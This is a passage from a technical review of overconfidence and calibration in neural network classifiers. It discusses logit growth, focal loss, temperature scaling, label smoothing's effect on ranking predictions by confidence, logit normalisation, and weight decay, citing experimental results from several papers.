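| Training time $t$ | Confidence, $a=0.1$ | Loss, $a=0.1$ | Confidence, $a=0.5$ | Loss, $a=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 4.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

Neither example moves, but the network's confidence in both wrong predictions increases. Test accuracy can rise at the same time because the direction of the weights is still improving.

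The paper also reports results for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. The norm (overall size) of its last layer's weights rose from 13.6 at epoch 50 to 27.5 at epoch 4,000. A logarithmic curve through these two points rises by about 2.2 each time the number of epochs doubles, and it comes within 1.6 of all four values recorded in between.

For deep networks, the theorem is exact only in restricted cases, such as training the last layer on fixed features that a linear classifier can separate. Neural collapse brings a network close to that case, since collapsed features are easy to separate and barely move relative to each other. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Clusters may form first, and the last layer's weights may then keep growing. Weight decay, which most practical training includes, eventually stops this growth.

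### Focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the idea of weight growth by replacing cross-entropy with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently:

$$L_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives cross-entropy. For the last layer's weights, they prove that the gradient of the focal loss equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

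$$\phi(p_y,\gamma)=(1-p_y)^{\gamma}-\gamma\,p_y(1-p_y)^{\gamma-1}\log p_y$$

| Probability of the true class | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

Focal loss pulls slightly harder than cross-entropy on examples that the network gets badly wrong, and much less on those it has already learned.

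They also relate focal loss to entropy. For $\gamma\ge1$, Bernoulli's inequality gives $(1-p_y)^\gamma\ge1-\gamma p_y$, and therefore

$$L_{\text{focal}}\ge-\log p_y+\gamma\,p_y\log p_y\ge L-\gamma H(p)$$

The last step holds because $-p_y\log p_y$ is one of the non-negative terms that make up the entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues interpret the bound as a sign that focal loss lowers cross-entropy while favouring high entropy. But it is a lower bound, so reducing the focal loss does not force the entropy up. They acknowledge that, with an ordinary label, focal loss is still lowest when the true class has probability 1.

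Focal loss therefore has no finite minimum on separable data either, and only slows the growth of the logits. For a large margin $m$, the loss shrinks like $e^{-(\gamma+1)m}$, so by the argument for the linear classifier, the margin grows like $\log t/(\gamma+1)$. At $\gamma=3$, the margin grows a quarter as fast as under cross-entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained four ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one with cross-entropy and three with focal loss at $\gamma=1$, 2 and 3. At first the focal-loss networks had larger weight norms in the last layer. The cross-entropy network's norm overtook all three between epochs 150 and 250 and was still the largest at the end of training. Its loss on misclassified test inputs climbed during the same period. Under focal loss, that loss rose far less and the entropy of wrong predictions stayed slightly higher. The cross-entropy network also had the longest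 feature vectors throughout training, followed by the others in order of $\gamma$.

| Training loss | Test error | ECE | Test loss | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling | Test loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.95% | 4.35% | 0.412 | 2.5 | 1.35% | 0.204 |
| Focal, $\gamma=1$ | 4.93% | 3.42% | 0.227 | 1.6 | 1.08% | 0.176 |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 4.98% | 2.36% | 0.186 | 1.2 | 0.91% | 0.177 |
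| Focal, $\gamma=3$ | 5.25% | 1.48% | 0.184 | 1.1 | 1.42% | 0.183 |

Most of the advantage of focal loss disappears after temperature scaling. Cross-entropy and focal loss with $\gamma=1$ give almost the same accuracy, and fitting one temperature per network shrinks the gap in test loss between them from 0.185 to 0.028, or by about 85%. Part of the remaining gap may arise because Mukhoti and colleagues chose temperatures to minimise ECE rather than loss.

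Temperature scaling closes less of the gap on CIFAR-100. It lowers the test loss of the cross-entropy ResNet-50 from 1.54 to 1.07, but the network with $\gamma=3$ has a loss of 0.87 both before and after scaling. About 29% of the original gap remains, although the two networks' error rates differ by only about half a percentage point.

The experiment changes more than scale. Focal loss changes the training of every layer, so it may also change where the features of misclassified images end up. Mukhoti and colleagues did not measure within-class spread.

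They also ran a simpler experiment in which features cannot cluster, because the model has no hidden layers. They trained logistic regression models with two weights on two-dimensional points, a tenth of which had flipped labels. Cross-entropy and focal loss ($\gamma=1$) produced the same decision regions, but the weights were much larger under cross-entropy. Almost all of the cross-entropy model's errors had a confidence above 0.9, while the focal loss model's errors had much lower confidence.

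Confident errors can therefore arise without any clustering. But the example slightly exaggerates the problem. A tenth of the labels far from the boundary are wrong, so a confidence of 0.9 is correct there, even on points counted as errors.

### A fixed classifier with an adjustable scale

A more direct way to vary scale is to fix the final layer. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, replaced the trained weight vectors with fixed ones in the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, all multiplied by an adjustable number $\beta$. If $v_i$ is the score of class $i$ before scaling, the log-probabilities of two classes differ by

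$$\log p_i-\log p_j=\beta\,c\,(v_i-v_j)$$

where $c$ is a constant slightly above 1 that depends only on the number of classes.

If the features are fixed, changing $\beta$ has exactly the same effect as changing the temperature. But the other layers train with $\beta$ in place, so they could compensate for a small $\beta$ by producing longer feature vectors.

Ni and colleagues trained a wide residual network with $\beta=1$ and with $\beta=K$, the number of classes:

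| Dataset and $\beta$ | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\beta=1$ | 91.99% | 66.91% | 0.77% |
| CIFAR-10, $\beta=10$ | 92.15% | 7.85% | 1.81% |
| CIFAR-100, $\beta=1$ | 72.22% | 68.96% | 6.31% |
| CIFAR-100, $\beta=100$ | 71.98% | 28.15% | 5.32% |

On CIFAR-10, the network with $\beta=1$ was right 92% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 0.25, so longer features had not made up for the small scale. The two networks were almost equally accurate, which shows that scale can greatly change confidence with little effect on accuracy. After temperature scaling, both were well calibrated.

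On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling left a calibration error of 5 to 6 percentage points at both values of $\beta$. It reduced the ECE of an ordinary trained classifier on the same type of network from 21.63% to 3.10%, so a single temperature worked better on that classifier's features.

Ni and colleagues' full method averages the probabilities of a trained classifier and a fixed one, adjusting the weight given to each during training to bring confidence close to accuracy. It reached an ECE of 0.76% on CIFAR-10 and 4.21% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling alone did better on CIFAR-100, reaching 3.10% with the ordinary network.

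### What each explanation predicts

If growing logits were the only cause of overconfidence, dividing all logits by a single temperature should restore calibration, and the ranking of predictions by confidence should barely change during late training. If the position of an input's features matters, some errors should have nearly the same logits as correct predictions, so any temperature would give both nearly the same confidence.

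The first prediction largely holds for average calibration. For the cross-entropy networks of Mukhoti and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 4.35% to 1.35% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.52% to 3.42% on CIFAR-100. This result is also compatible with clustering, because a single temperature can calibrate even a completely collapsed network, in which confidence carries no information about errors.

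The order of predictions is a better test. Mukhoti and colleagues report how many test images received a confidence above 0.99 and how accurate those predictions were. Their percentages translate into these approximate counts for two cross-entropy networks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Network | All errors | Images above 0.99 | Errors among them | Images above 0.99 after scaling | Errors among them |
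|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 495 | 9,593 | 315 | 733 | 2 |
| ResNet-110 | 489 | 9,711 | 356 | 1,150 | 30 |

Before scaling, about two thirds of all errors had a confidence above 0.99. After scaling, almost none of the ResNet-50's errors did, as the scale explanation predicts. The errors were already less certain than the most confident correct predictions, but inflated logits had pushed the confidence of both groups close to 1.

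In the ResNet-110, by contrast, about 30 errors remained among the 1,150 most confident predictions, where a random choice of images would have included 56. A higher temperature would lower the confidence of both these errors and the correct predictions around them. Yet this network had the lower ECE after scaling, 1.09% against 1.35%, so the difference did not show up in the calibration error. The counts come from one run of each network, and some of the 30 images may be mislabeled.

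Temperature scaling can fail even when position is not responsible, because the length of the logit vector can vary from image to image. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes dividing each image's logits by their length after training, which in effect gives each image its own temperature. If this moved the remaining errors down the confidence ranking, differences in logit length would explain them better than position would.

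*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) argues that networks trained with logits of constant length can still become overconfident because of atypical training images with ambiguous content or labels.

### When classes overlap

Ambiguous images are also the subject of a proof that temperature scaling can fail. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, consider data in which the same input can belong to more than one class. They allow an ideal form of temperature scaling that fits $T$ to the true class probabilities instead of a limited set of labelled examples. The proof has three main conditions:

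- The $k$ classes are about equally common, and a fixed share of them overlap. Each of these shares at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its inputs with a small number of other classes.
- The network fits every training example confidently. The logit of the labelled class exceeds all others by more than $\log k$, while the other logits differ from each other by a bounded amount.
- In the overlapping regions, the logit of the labelled class changes little in a small neighbourhood around many of the training examples.

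The number of training examples must also be large compared with the number of classes. Under these conditions, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, is at least of order $(1-\alpha-1/k)\log k$ at the best temperature. Assigning every class equal probability also gives a divergence of order $\log k$, so for many classes the scaled network is asymptotically no better than a random guess.

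A simple case shows why. Suppose an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but lies next to a training image labelled "cat". The network gives "cat" a logit of $m$ and every other class, including "dog", a logit of zero. At temperature $T$ the probability of "dog" is

$$\frac{1}{e^{m/T}+k-1}\le\frac{1}{k}$$

No temperature can raise the probability of "dog" above $1/k$, although its true value is one half. The best temperature for this image gives "cat" a probability of exactly one half and leaves a divergence of $\tfrac12\log(k-1)$, which is 1.10 for ten classes and 3.45 for 1,000. The logits don't show that "dog" is more likely than "ship", and rescaling them cannot recover that information. A misclassified image at a wrong class mean has the same problem.

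In this example the confidence itself is correct, since "cat" has a probability of one half and is right half the time. The theorem concerns the whole set of probabilities and does not show that ECE must stay high. But if an unambiguous cat image had the same logits as the ambiguous one, no single temperature could give the unambiguous image a confidence near 1 and the ambiguous image a confidence of one half.

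How far the theorem applies to ordinary datasets depends on how many of their classes overlap. Chidambaram and Ge checked the second condition on ResNeXt-50 networks. On CIFAR-10 training images, the largest logit averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4, a gap far above $\log 10=2.3$. But these are averages, and the condition covers every training example.

Their experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. With two heavily overlapping Gaussian classes, they report a test loss of 3.73 or 4.30 after temperature scaling, depending on the overlap. A very high temperature would give both classes a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, whatever the labels, so the fitted temperatures must have been far from the best ones. The same objection applies to their loss of 5.95 on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, since equal probabilities for the ten classes would give a loss of 2.30.

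### What scale leaves over

If training changed only the scale of the logits, the loss after ideal temperature scaling would stay constant. But in the ResNet-18 run of Berta and colleagues, that loss was still falling after the raw loss had passed its minimum.

That change was an improvement, but training too long on noisy labels can make the direction of the weights worse. In the linear setting of Wu and colleagues, a classifier that fits every noisy training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error rate for a broad class of problems, while gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping point needs only polynomially many. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) prove a similar gap for Gaussian classes with randomly flipped labels in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*. Rescaling the weights cannot close this gap,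 because the error rate does not depend on the length of the weight vector.

Growing logits better explain the average overconfidence of networks trained with cross-entropy, at least on CIFAR-10, where a single temperature removes more than two thirds of the ECE in Mukhoti and colleagues' networks. Logit growth explains much less about why particular errors rank among the most confident predictions. Multiplying all logits by the same number cannot make two images with different patterns of logits look alike, so when no temperature can separate errors from correct answers, their similarity must come from the features.

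## Label smoothing gives tighter clusters and softer probabilities

Long training usually tightens the clusters and enlarges the logits together, but label smoothing tightens the clusters while shrinking the logits. It replaces the usual training target for class $k$, $y_k$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, with

$$(1-\delta)\,y_k+\frac{\delta}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\delta=0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others.

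Label smoothing would barely change how predictions rank by confidence if only logit scale mattered. If clustering matters too, smoothing should make errors harder to distinguish from correct predictions, even though it makes the network less confident in both.

### Tighter clusters and lost resemblances

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, plotted the features of three classes at a time on the plane through those classes' weight vectors. They used an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and an Inception-v4 on ImageNet. The training features formed broad clusters with ordinary targets, but much tighter clusters, arranged in regular triangles, with label smoothing of 0.1. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

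Their explanation starts from the squared distance between a feature vector and a weight vector:

$$\|h-w_k\|^2=\|h\|^2-2\,w_k\cdot h+\|w_k\|^2$$

In the squared distance $\|h - w_k\|^2$ between the features and the weight vector of class $k$, the term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class and $\|w_k\|^2$ is usually similar, so a larger logit means a nearer weight vector. Label smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target, so the loss is lowest when the features lie near the true class's weight vector and equally far from all the others. With ordinary targets, the wrong classes' logits can differ, so the features of a cat image can stay closer to the weight vector for "dog" than to the one for "ship".

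Smoothing reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) almost as much as temperature scaling did:

| Task | Ordinary targets | Ordinary targets, temperature scaling | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| English–German translation | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Müller and colleagues found this surprising, since tight clusters seem to leave little room for confidence to vary. On held-out CIFAR-100 images, however, one of the plotted classes spread from its tight training cluster towards the centre, where confidence is lower. Good calibration therefore accompanied test features that were less tightly clustered than the training features.

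With ordinary targets, the features of ImageNet training images varied continuously between two breeds of poodle and the tench, a fish, so they showed how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. In tightening the clusters, smoothing virtually erased this information. Müller and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the identity of a training image and the difference between two logits, using 600 images from two classes. Late in training it fell, especially with smoothing, to slightly above $\log 2$. At exactly $\log 2$, the difference would reveal only the image's class.

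The loss also affected distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. On MNIST, a large network trained with dropout, a different form of regularisation, had a test error of 0.67%, and the small network that learned from it reached 0.74%. Smoothing lowered the large network's error to 0.59%, but the small network's rose to 0.91%.

These measurements of lost information were made on training images, so they do not show that misclassified test images lose as much. But the differences that smoothing removes could reveal an error. For example, the true class of a misclassified image might have a higher logit than the other classes that the network did not predict.

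### Calibration after correcting for scale

In their 2024 paper on label smoothing, Guo and colleagues compared cross-entropy with smoothing of 0.05. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for both CIFAR-100 and STL-10. After 800 epochs, smoothing had produced a lower NC1, a more symmetric arrangement of the classes (NC2), and shorter weight and feature vectors. The table gives the ECE in 20 bins, with fitted temperatures in brackets:

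| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Smoothing | Cross-entropy after scaling | Smoothing after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13% | 3.78% | 1.41% (1.4) | 1.89% (0.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.89% | 6.73% | 5.56% (1.3) | 6.52% (1.1) |
| STL-10 | 10.51% | 12.51% | 1.30% (1.5) | 2.12% (0.6) |

Before temperature scaling, label smoothing gave the lower ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the shorter vectors. On STL-10, the vectors were so short that the logits became too small, and the fitted temperature of 0.6 enlarged them. After temperature scaling, smoothing gave the higher ECE on all three datasets, which Guo and colleagues attribute to stronger clustering.

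In the ten-class model, smaller logits could hide the effect of clustering on errors. Suppose that without smoothing the margin is 6.90, and an error lies seven tenths of the way from the true class mean to the wrong one. The network's confidence in the wrong class is then 0.89. Smoothing of 0.05 raises $s$ from 0.01 to 0.06, which lowers the margin to 5.06. If tighter clustering also moves the error to eight tenths of the way, confidence still falls to 0.84. Rescaling the logits to the original margin would then raise it to 0.95.

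The measured differences are weak evidence that this happens in trained networks. After temperature scaling they are only 0.48, 0.96 and 0.82 percentage points, and the table has one value per network, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Smoothing also lowered the test error and made the class means more symmetric, and either change could affect the remaining ECE. Clustering also doesn't necessarily lead to a higher ECE, since even a fully collapsed network can reach an ECE of zero after temperature scaling.

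Varying the amount of smoothing could help separate within-class spread from logit scale. Guo and colleagues found that NC1 first fell and then rose as $\delta$ increased, while the weight and feature vectors kept getting shorter. Two networks on opposite sides of the NC1 minimum could therefore have the same spread but different scales. Guo and colleagues compared collapse, vector length and test error across values of $\delta$, but not ECE.

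### Ranking predictions by confidence

Clustering should harm the ranking of predictions more directly than it harms ECE. Selective classification offers a way to measure that harm. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence $c_i$ on image $i$ is at least $\tau$. Its coverage is the share of images it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau],\qquad
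\text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau]\;\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\ne y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau]}$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A risk–coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. If confidence is informative, the risk falls as the model declines to classify more images. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* reports that, on ImageNet, one large vision transformer could classify 61.9% of the images with an error rate of 2%. It also reports that an EfficientNet-V2-XL never reached a risk below 5%, and that at low coverage its risk rose as it declined more images.

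The usual training code for EfficientNet-V2 includes label smoothing. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) aimed to isolate its effect by varying only the amount of smoothing between runs of the same network. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S-16) on ImageNet, and a DeepLabV3+ network on Cityscapes, where the task is to classify each pixel of a street scene. They avoided augmentations that blend images and their labels, because those also soften the targets.

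Smoothing worsened the risk–coverage curves of all three networks, and stronger smoothing worsened them more. The smoothed networks sometimes had a slightly lower risk when they answered nearly every image, but their risk was higher than that of the unsmoothed networks at lower coverage. With a risk limit of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage. In one Cityscapes scene, the networks with and without smoothing both misclassified part of a sidewalk as road, but only the smoothed one ranked this error among its most certain predictions.

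A further test shows how errors move up the ranking. Xia and colleagues ranked 40,000 ImageNet photographs together with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and kept the most confident tenth. The table counts only the photographs in that tenth:

| Smoothing | ResNet-50: photographs | ResNet-50: errors | ViT-S-16: photographs | ViT-S-16: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,940 | 94 (1.2%) | 8,529 | 90 (1.1%) |
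| 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 (2.3%) | 8,229 | 158 (1.9%) |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 (3.3%) | 7,927 | 196 (2.5%) |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 (3.8%) | 7,618 | 254 (3.3%) |

With the strongest smoothing, the most confident tenth contained fewer photographs but nearly three times as many errors on them.

Smoothing also worsened the ranking of predictions by confidence in a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and in a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The effect was weaker on small tables of bank and online-shopping data. With only two classes, as in the film-review task, multiplying all logits by the same positive number cannot change this ranking. A change in overall logit scale therefore cannot explain why the ranking got worse there, which happened even though the smoothed networks made fewer errors.

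### Unequal pressure on the largest logit

Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing the gradients of the two losses. Let $\pi_k$ be the true probability that an image belongs to class $k$, while $p_k$ remains the network's prediction. The expected cross-entropy for the image is

$$L=-\sum_k\pi_k\log p_k=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-\sum_k\pi_k z_k$$

and its derivative with respect to a logit is

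$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\pi_k$$

Smoothing replaces $\pi_k$ with $(1-\delta)\pi_k+\delta/K$, which adds $\delta(\pi_k-1/K)$ to the derivative. For the predicted class, the true probability is $1-P_{\text{error}}$, where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong. The addition to the derivative for the largest logit is therefore

$$\delta\left(1-P_{\text{error}}-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

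Gradient descent moves a logit against its derivative, so a positive addition to the derivative lowers the largest logit. With ten classes and $\delta=0.1$, the addition is 0.08 for a prediction with a 10% chance of error, but only 0.03 for one with a 60% chance. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence most on predictions that are probably right. This makes wrong predictions more confident relative to correct ones, even if confidence falls overall.

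This would not happen if the network fitted the smoothed targets perfectly. The probability of the predicted class would then be $(1-\delta)(1-P_{\text{error}})+\delta/K$, which still ranks predictions by their chance of being right. The ranking therefore gets worse only if the network fits some images better than others.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, make a similar argument with ordinary training labels. They show that smoothing adds the following term to the loss, where $\bar z$ is the average logit:

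$$\delta(z_y-\bar z)=\frac{\delta}{K}\sum_{z_k<z_y}(z_y-z_k)+\frac{\delta}{K}\sum_{z_k>z_y}(z_y-z_k)$$

The second sum contains only classes that the network ranks above the true one, so it is zero for a correct prediction. For a wrong prediction it is negative and lowers the loss further as the wrong class's lead grows. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification. In a small transformer on ImageNet, smoothing raised accuracy from 74.21% to 75.91%. A penalty based on the first sum alone gave 75.98%, while one based on the second alone reduced accuracy to 73.63%.

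Label smoothing changes a single training step less than its name suggests. Suppose a ten-class network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.9 and the true class 0.05. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the wrong and true logits are 0.90 and −0.95 without smoothing, and 0.89 and −0.86 with smoothing of 0.1. Training with smoothing still lowers the wrong logit and raises the true one, but the gradient on the true logit is about a tenth smaller.

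The gradient argument is also incomplete for networks that classify nearly every training image correctly. With ordinary labels, smoothing adds the same amount, $\delta(1-1/K)$, to the derivative for the largest logit on almost every training image, so any difference between correct and wrong predictions must come from how the network generalises to new images. Xia and colleagues found that, among test predictions with similar confidence, errors had larger top logits than correct predictions in the smoothed networks, while the two groups had roughly the same top logits under plain cross-entropy.

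Other methods try to keep the benefits of smoothing by varying its strength. *FedLAS* (2026) adjusts the strength for each training image, because a network can be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration.

### Restoring the ranking

Logit normalisation can repair much of the damage without retraining. Instead of using the softmax probability, it subtracts the average logit, divides by the length of the resulting vector and takes the largest entry as the confidence score:

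$$\max_k\frac{z_k-\bar z}{\|z-\bar z\|_p},\qquad \|v\|_p=\Bigl(\sum_k|v_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p=2$ gives the ordinary length. Engineers choose $p$ on held-out images to get the best risk–coverage curve. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, normalisation greatly improved the ranking in networks trained with label smoothing, bringing the ViT-S-16 and the Cityscapes network close to their counterparts trained with cross-entropy. It made little difference to the cross-entropy networks.

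Xia and colleagues attribute this to the larger top logits on errors. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, but they prove that it lowers the ratio of the largest logit to the logit vector's length if all logits are positive. The proof does not directly cover the formula above, because subtracting the average removes any added constant. They argue that the effect persists because the few largest logits mostly determine both the softmax and the normalised score. They also confirm that, at similar confidence, predictions with larger top logits usually get lower normalised scores.

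The geometry of the ten-class model gives another way to see this. Take two images with a confidence of 0.73 in their predicted class, at a margin of 6.90:

| Position of the features | Largest logit minus average | Normalised score ($p=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 46% of the way from the overall centre to its class mean | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, 60% of the way from the true class mean to the wrong one | 3.45 | 0.77 |

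For the correctly classified image, the network gives all nine losing classes the same small probability. The misclassified image has a clear runner-up, the true class, which lengthens its logit vector. The two images have the same softmax confidence, but the error ranks lower after normalisation. The normalised scores do not depend on the margin, so they reflect position alone. This may also explain why errors have larger top logits in smoothed networks, since Müller and colleagues saw held-out features spread towards the centre. Xia and colleagues did not measure feature positions, so the link remains untested.

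*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* explains the success of normalisation differently. It attributes poor rankings to underconfidence, especially when a network gives too much probability to the least likely classes, and notes that a large $p$ reduces the influence of those classes. Normalisation improved 58 of the 84 ImageNet classifiers tested. With it, the EfficientNet-V2-XL that could not reach a 2% error rate did so at 55.3% coverage. Xia and colleagues object that low confidence in general cannot explain a bad ranking unless it affects correct predictions and errors differently. It does in the two-image example, because only the correctly classified image spreads its remaining probability evenly over the losing classes.

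### One effect or two?

The gradient and clustering accounts partly describe the same process. Because logits are linear in the features, a loss term that acts on a logit also moves the features. The derivative of the smoothing term $\delta(z_y-\bar z)$ with respect to the feature vector is $\delta(w_y-\bar w)$, where $\bar w$ is the average weight vector. Smoothing therefore pulls each training image's features away from its true class's weight vector and towards the centre, while cross-entropy pushes them outwards. In the free-feature model, these two effects balance where the features of each class have collapsed to their mean.

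Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that the gradients on misclassified images contribute to the clustering. Their method, MaxSup, applies the smoothing penalty to the largest logit instead of the true class's logit, so it differs from label smoothing only when a training image is misclassified. In ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the within-class variation of features on held-out images was 0.331 without smoothing, 0.254 with label smoothing and 0.300 with MaxSup. Changing which logit is penalised therefore removed about 60% of the tightening.

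MaxSup also kept more information useful for other tasks than label smoothing did. A linear classifier trained on the ImageNet features reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the network had been trained without smoothing, 74.6% with label smoothing and 81.0% with MaxSup. Penalizing the length of the whole logit vector gave the lowest accuracy, 72.4%, even though it left more within-class variation on held-out images (0.314) than MaxSup did. Within-class variation is therefore an unreliable measure of how much information the features retain.

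The two accounts differ on whether the ranking can be repaired. If errors had exactly the same features as correct predictions, no function of the logits could separate them. Logit normalisation does separate many of them, so the smoothed networks still contained information about their errors that softmax confidence did not reflect. This is evidence against complete clustering as the cause of the poor ranking, but errors could still lie part of the way into a wrong cluster. Xia and colleagues did not measure within-class spread, and Guo and colleagues did not measure ranking. Measuring both in the same networks would show whether the errors that still rank high after normalisation are the ones closest to a wrong class mean.

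## Experiments that change how far features are compressed

Like label smoothing, weight decay keeps the logits small but can also make the features cluster more tightly. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) examine how well temperature scaling can recalibrate networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. They call one network more "calibratable" than another if it has a lower ECE after recalibration.

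They attribute poor results after repair to compression, meaning that the features retain less information about the particular image. Compression is related to within-class spread but distinct from it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, clusters that appeared collapsed when measured by NC1 still held information about the original classes.

### Weight decay

Wang and Zhang first trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a range of weight decay strengths. As weight decay increased, raw ECE fell and then rose. Recalibrated ECE kept rising, although it was almost always below raw ECE.

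The free-feature model predicts the initial fall in raw ECE, because stronger penalties lower the margin. Beyond some penalty strength, the logits probably become too small, making the network underconfident. Temperature scaling corrects logits that are too large or too small, so their scale can't explain the steady rise in recalibrated ECE.

In Wang and Zhang's main comparison, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the ResNet-18's recalibrated ECE from 2.61% to 4.60%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy also rose, from 73.8% to 77.3%, so they ask whether low recalibrated ECE and high accuracy inherently conflict. Results on other datasets suggest they need not. On Tiny ImageNet, the stronger weight decay raised recalibrated ECE from 1.43% to 1.66% and lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.1%. Both measures also got worse on SVHN.

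### Layer by layer

To find out where in the network the damage occurs, Wang and Zhang froze the bottom layers of trained networks up to a chosen depth. They trained a new linear classifier on the features at that depth for ten epochs, applied temperature scaling and measured the result. They repeated this at many depths, for several architectures and for weight decay strengths between 0.00005 and 0.0005.

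Accuracy rose with depth. Recalibrated ECE fell through most of the network and then climbed sharply in the top few layers. Its minimum was almost the same for all strengths of weight decay, so the networks differed mainly in how it changed in the top layers. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, but it was weaker.

The top layers added little accuracy. In the ResNet-18, moving the linear classifier from the 15th layer to the 17th raised average accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points but increased recalibrated ECE considerably. Accuracy was nearly constant and temperature scaling removes differences in overall logit scale, so neither is a major confound. The features at both depths also come from the same network, so differences between training runs cannot explain the result.

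### Estimating the information that remains

Wang and Zhang estimated compression in two ways. One is the number of bits needed to store a batch of feature vectors to within a given error $\epsilon$. If the columns of $Z$ are $m$ feature vectors with $d$ entries each, the basic formula is

$$L(Z,\epsilon)=\frac{m+d}{2}\,\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{d}{m\epsilon^2}ZZ^\top\right)$$

Compact sets of features need fewer bits to encode. Wang and Zhang used an extension of this formula for data with several classes. However, at a fixed $\epsilon$, the number of bits also falls if every feature vector becomes shorter, which stronger weight decay can cause. The estimate therefore mixes compression with scale unless the features have a common length.

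The other estimate comes from trying to reconstruct the image. The mutual information between an image $x$ and its features $h$ satisfies

$$I(x;h)=H(x)-H(x\mid h)\ge H(x)-R(x\mid h)$$

where $R(x\mid h)$ is the expected reconstruction error. The entropy of the images, $H(x)$, is the same for every network, so a lower reconstruction error indicates that more information remains. Wang and Zhang trained a small decoder with two convolutional layers for 30 epochs to rebuild the images from the features. A decoder can learn to rescale its input, so feature length matters less here. But a small decoder may also fail to recover information that the features still contain in a complicated form.

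Both estimates correlated with recalibrated ECE. Networks with stronger weight decay retained less information in their last feature layer and had a higher recalibrated ECE. Reconstruction error grew with depth and rose sharply in the last few layers, where recalibrated ECE also rose. At the 11th and 13th layers of the ResNet-18, all the networks had similar reconstruction error and recalibrated ECE. At the 15th and 17th layers, both increased more in networks with stronger weight decay.

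This agreement is still a correlation. Weight decay changes many properties of the top layers at once, and compression is only one of them.

### Freezing layers from the top down

A more direct test is to stop training the top layers early. In a first version, Wang and Zhang froze a chosen layer and every layer above it from a chosen epoch onwards. Freezing earlier lowered recalibrated ECE but also accuracy. A few combinations balanced calibration and accuracy better than full training, such as freezing a ResNet-18 from its 16th layer upwards before epoch 30, but the results depended heavily on the choice of layer and epoch.

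Their full method, progressively layer-peeled training, spreads the freezing over the whole run:

1. Divide the layers into $K$ groups and the training time into $K$ phases.
2. Train the whole network during the first phase.
3. Freeze the top group and train the remaining layers during the next phase.
4. Freeze one more group after each phase, so that only the bottom group trains in the last one.

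Frozen layers still take part in every prediction and pass gradients down to the layers below, but their own weights no longer change. Of $T$ epochs in total, phase $k$ receives

$$T_k=\left\lfloor\frac{k^\gamma-(k-1)^\gamma}{K^\gamma}\,T\right\rfloor$$

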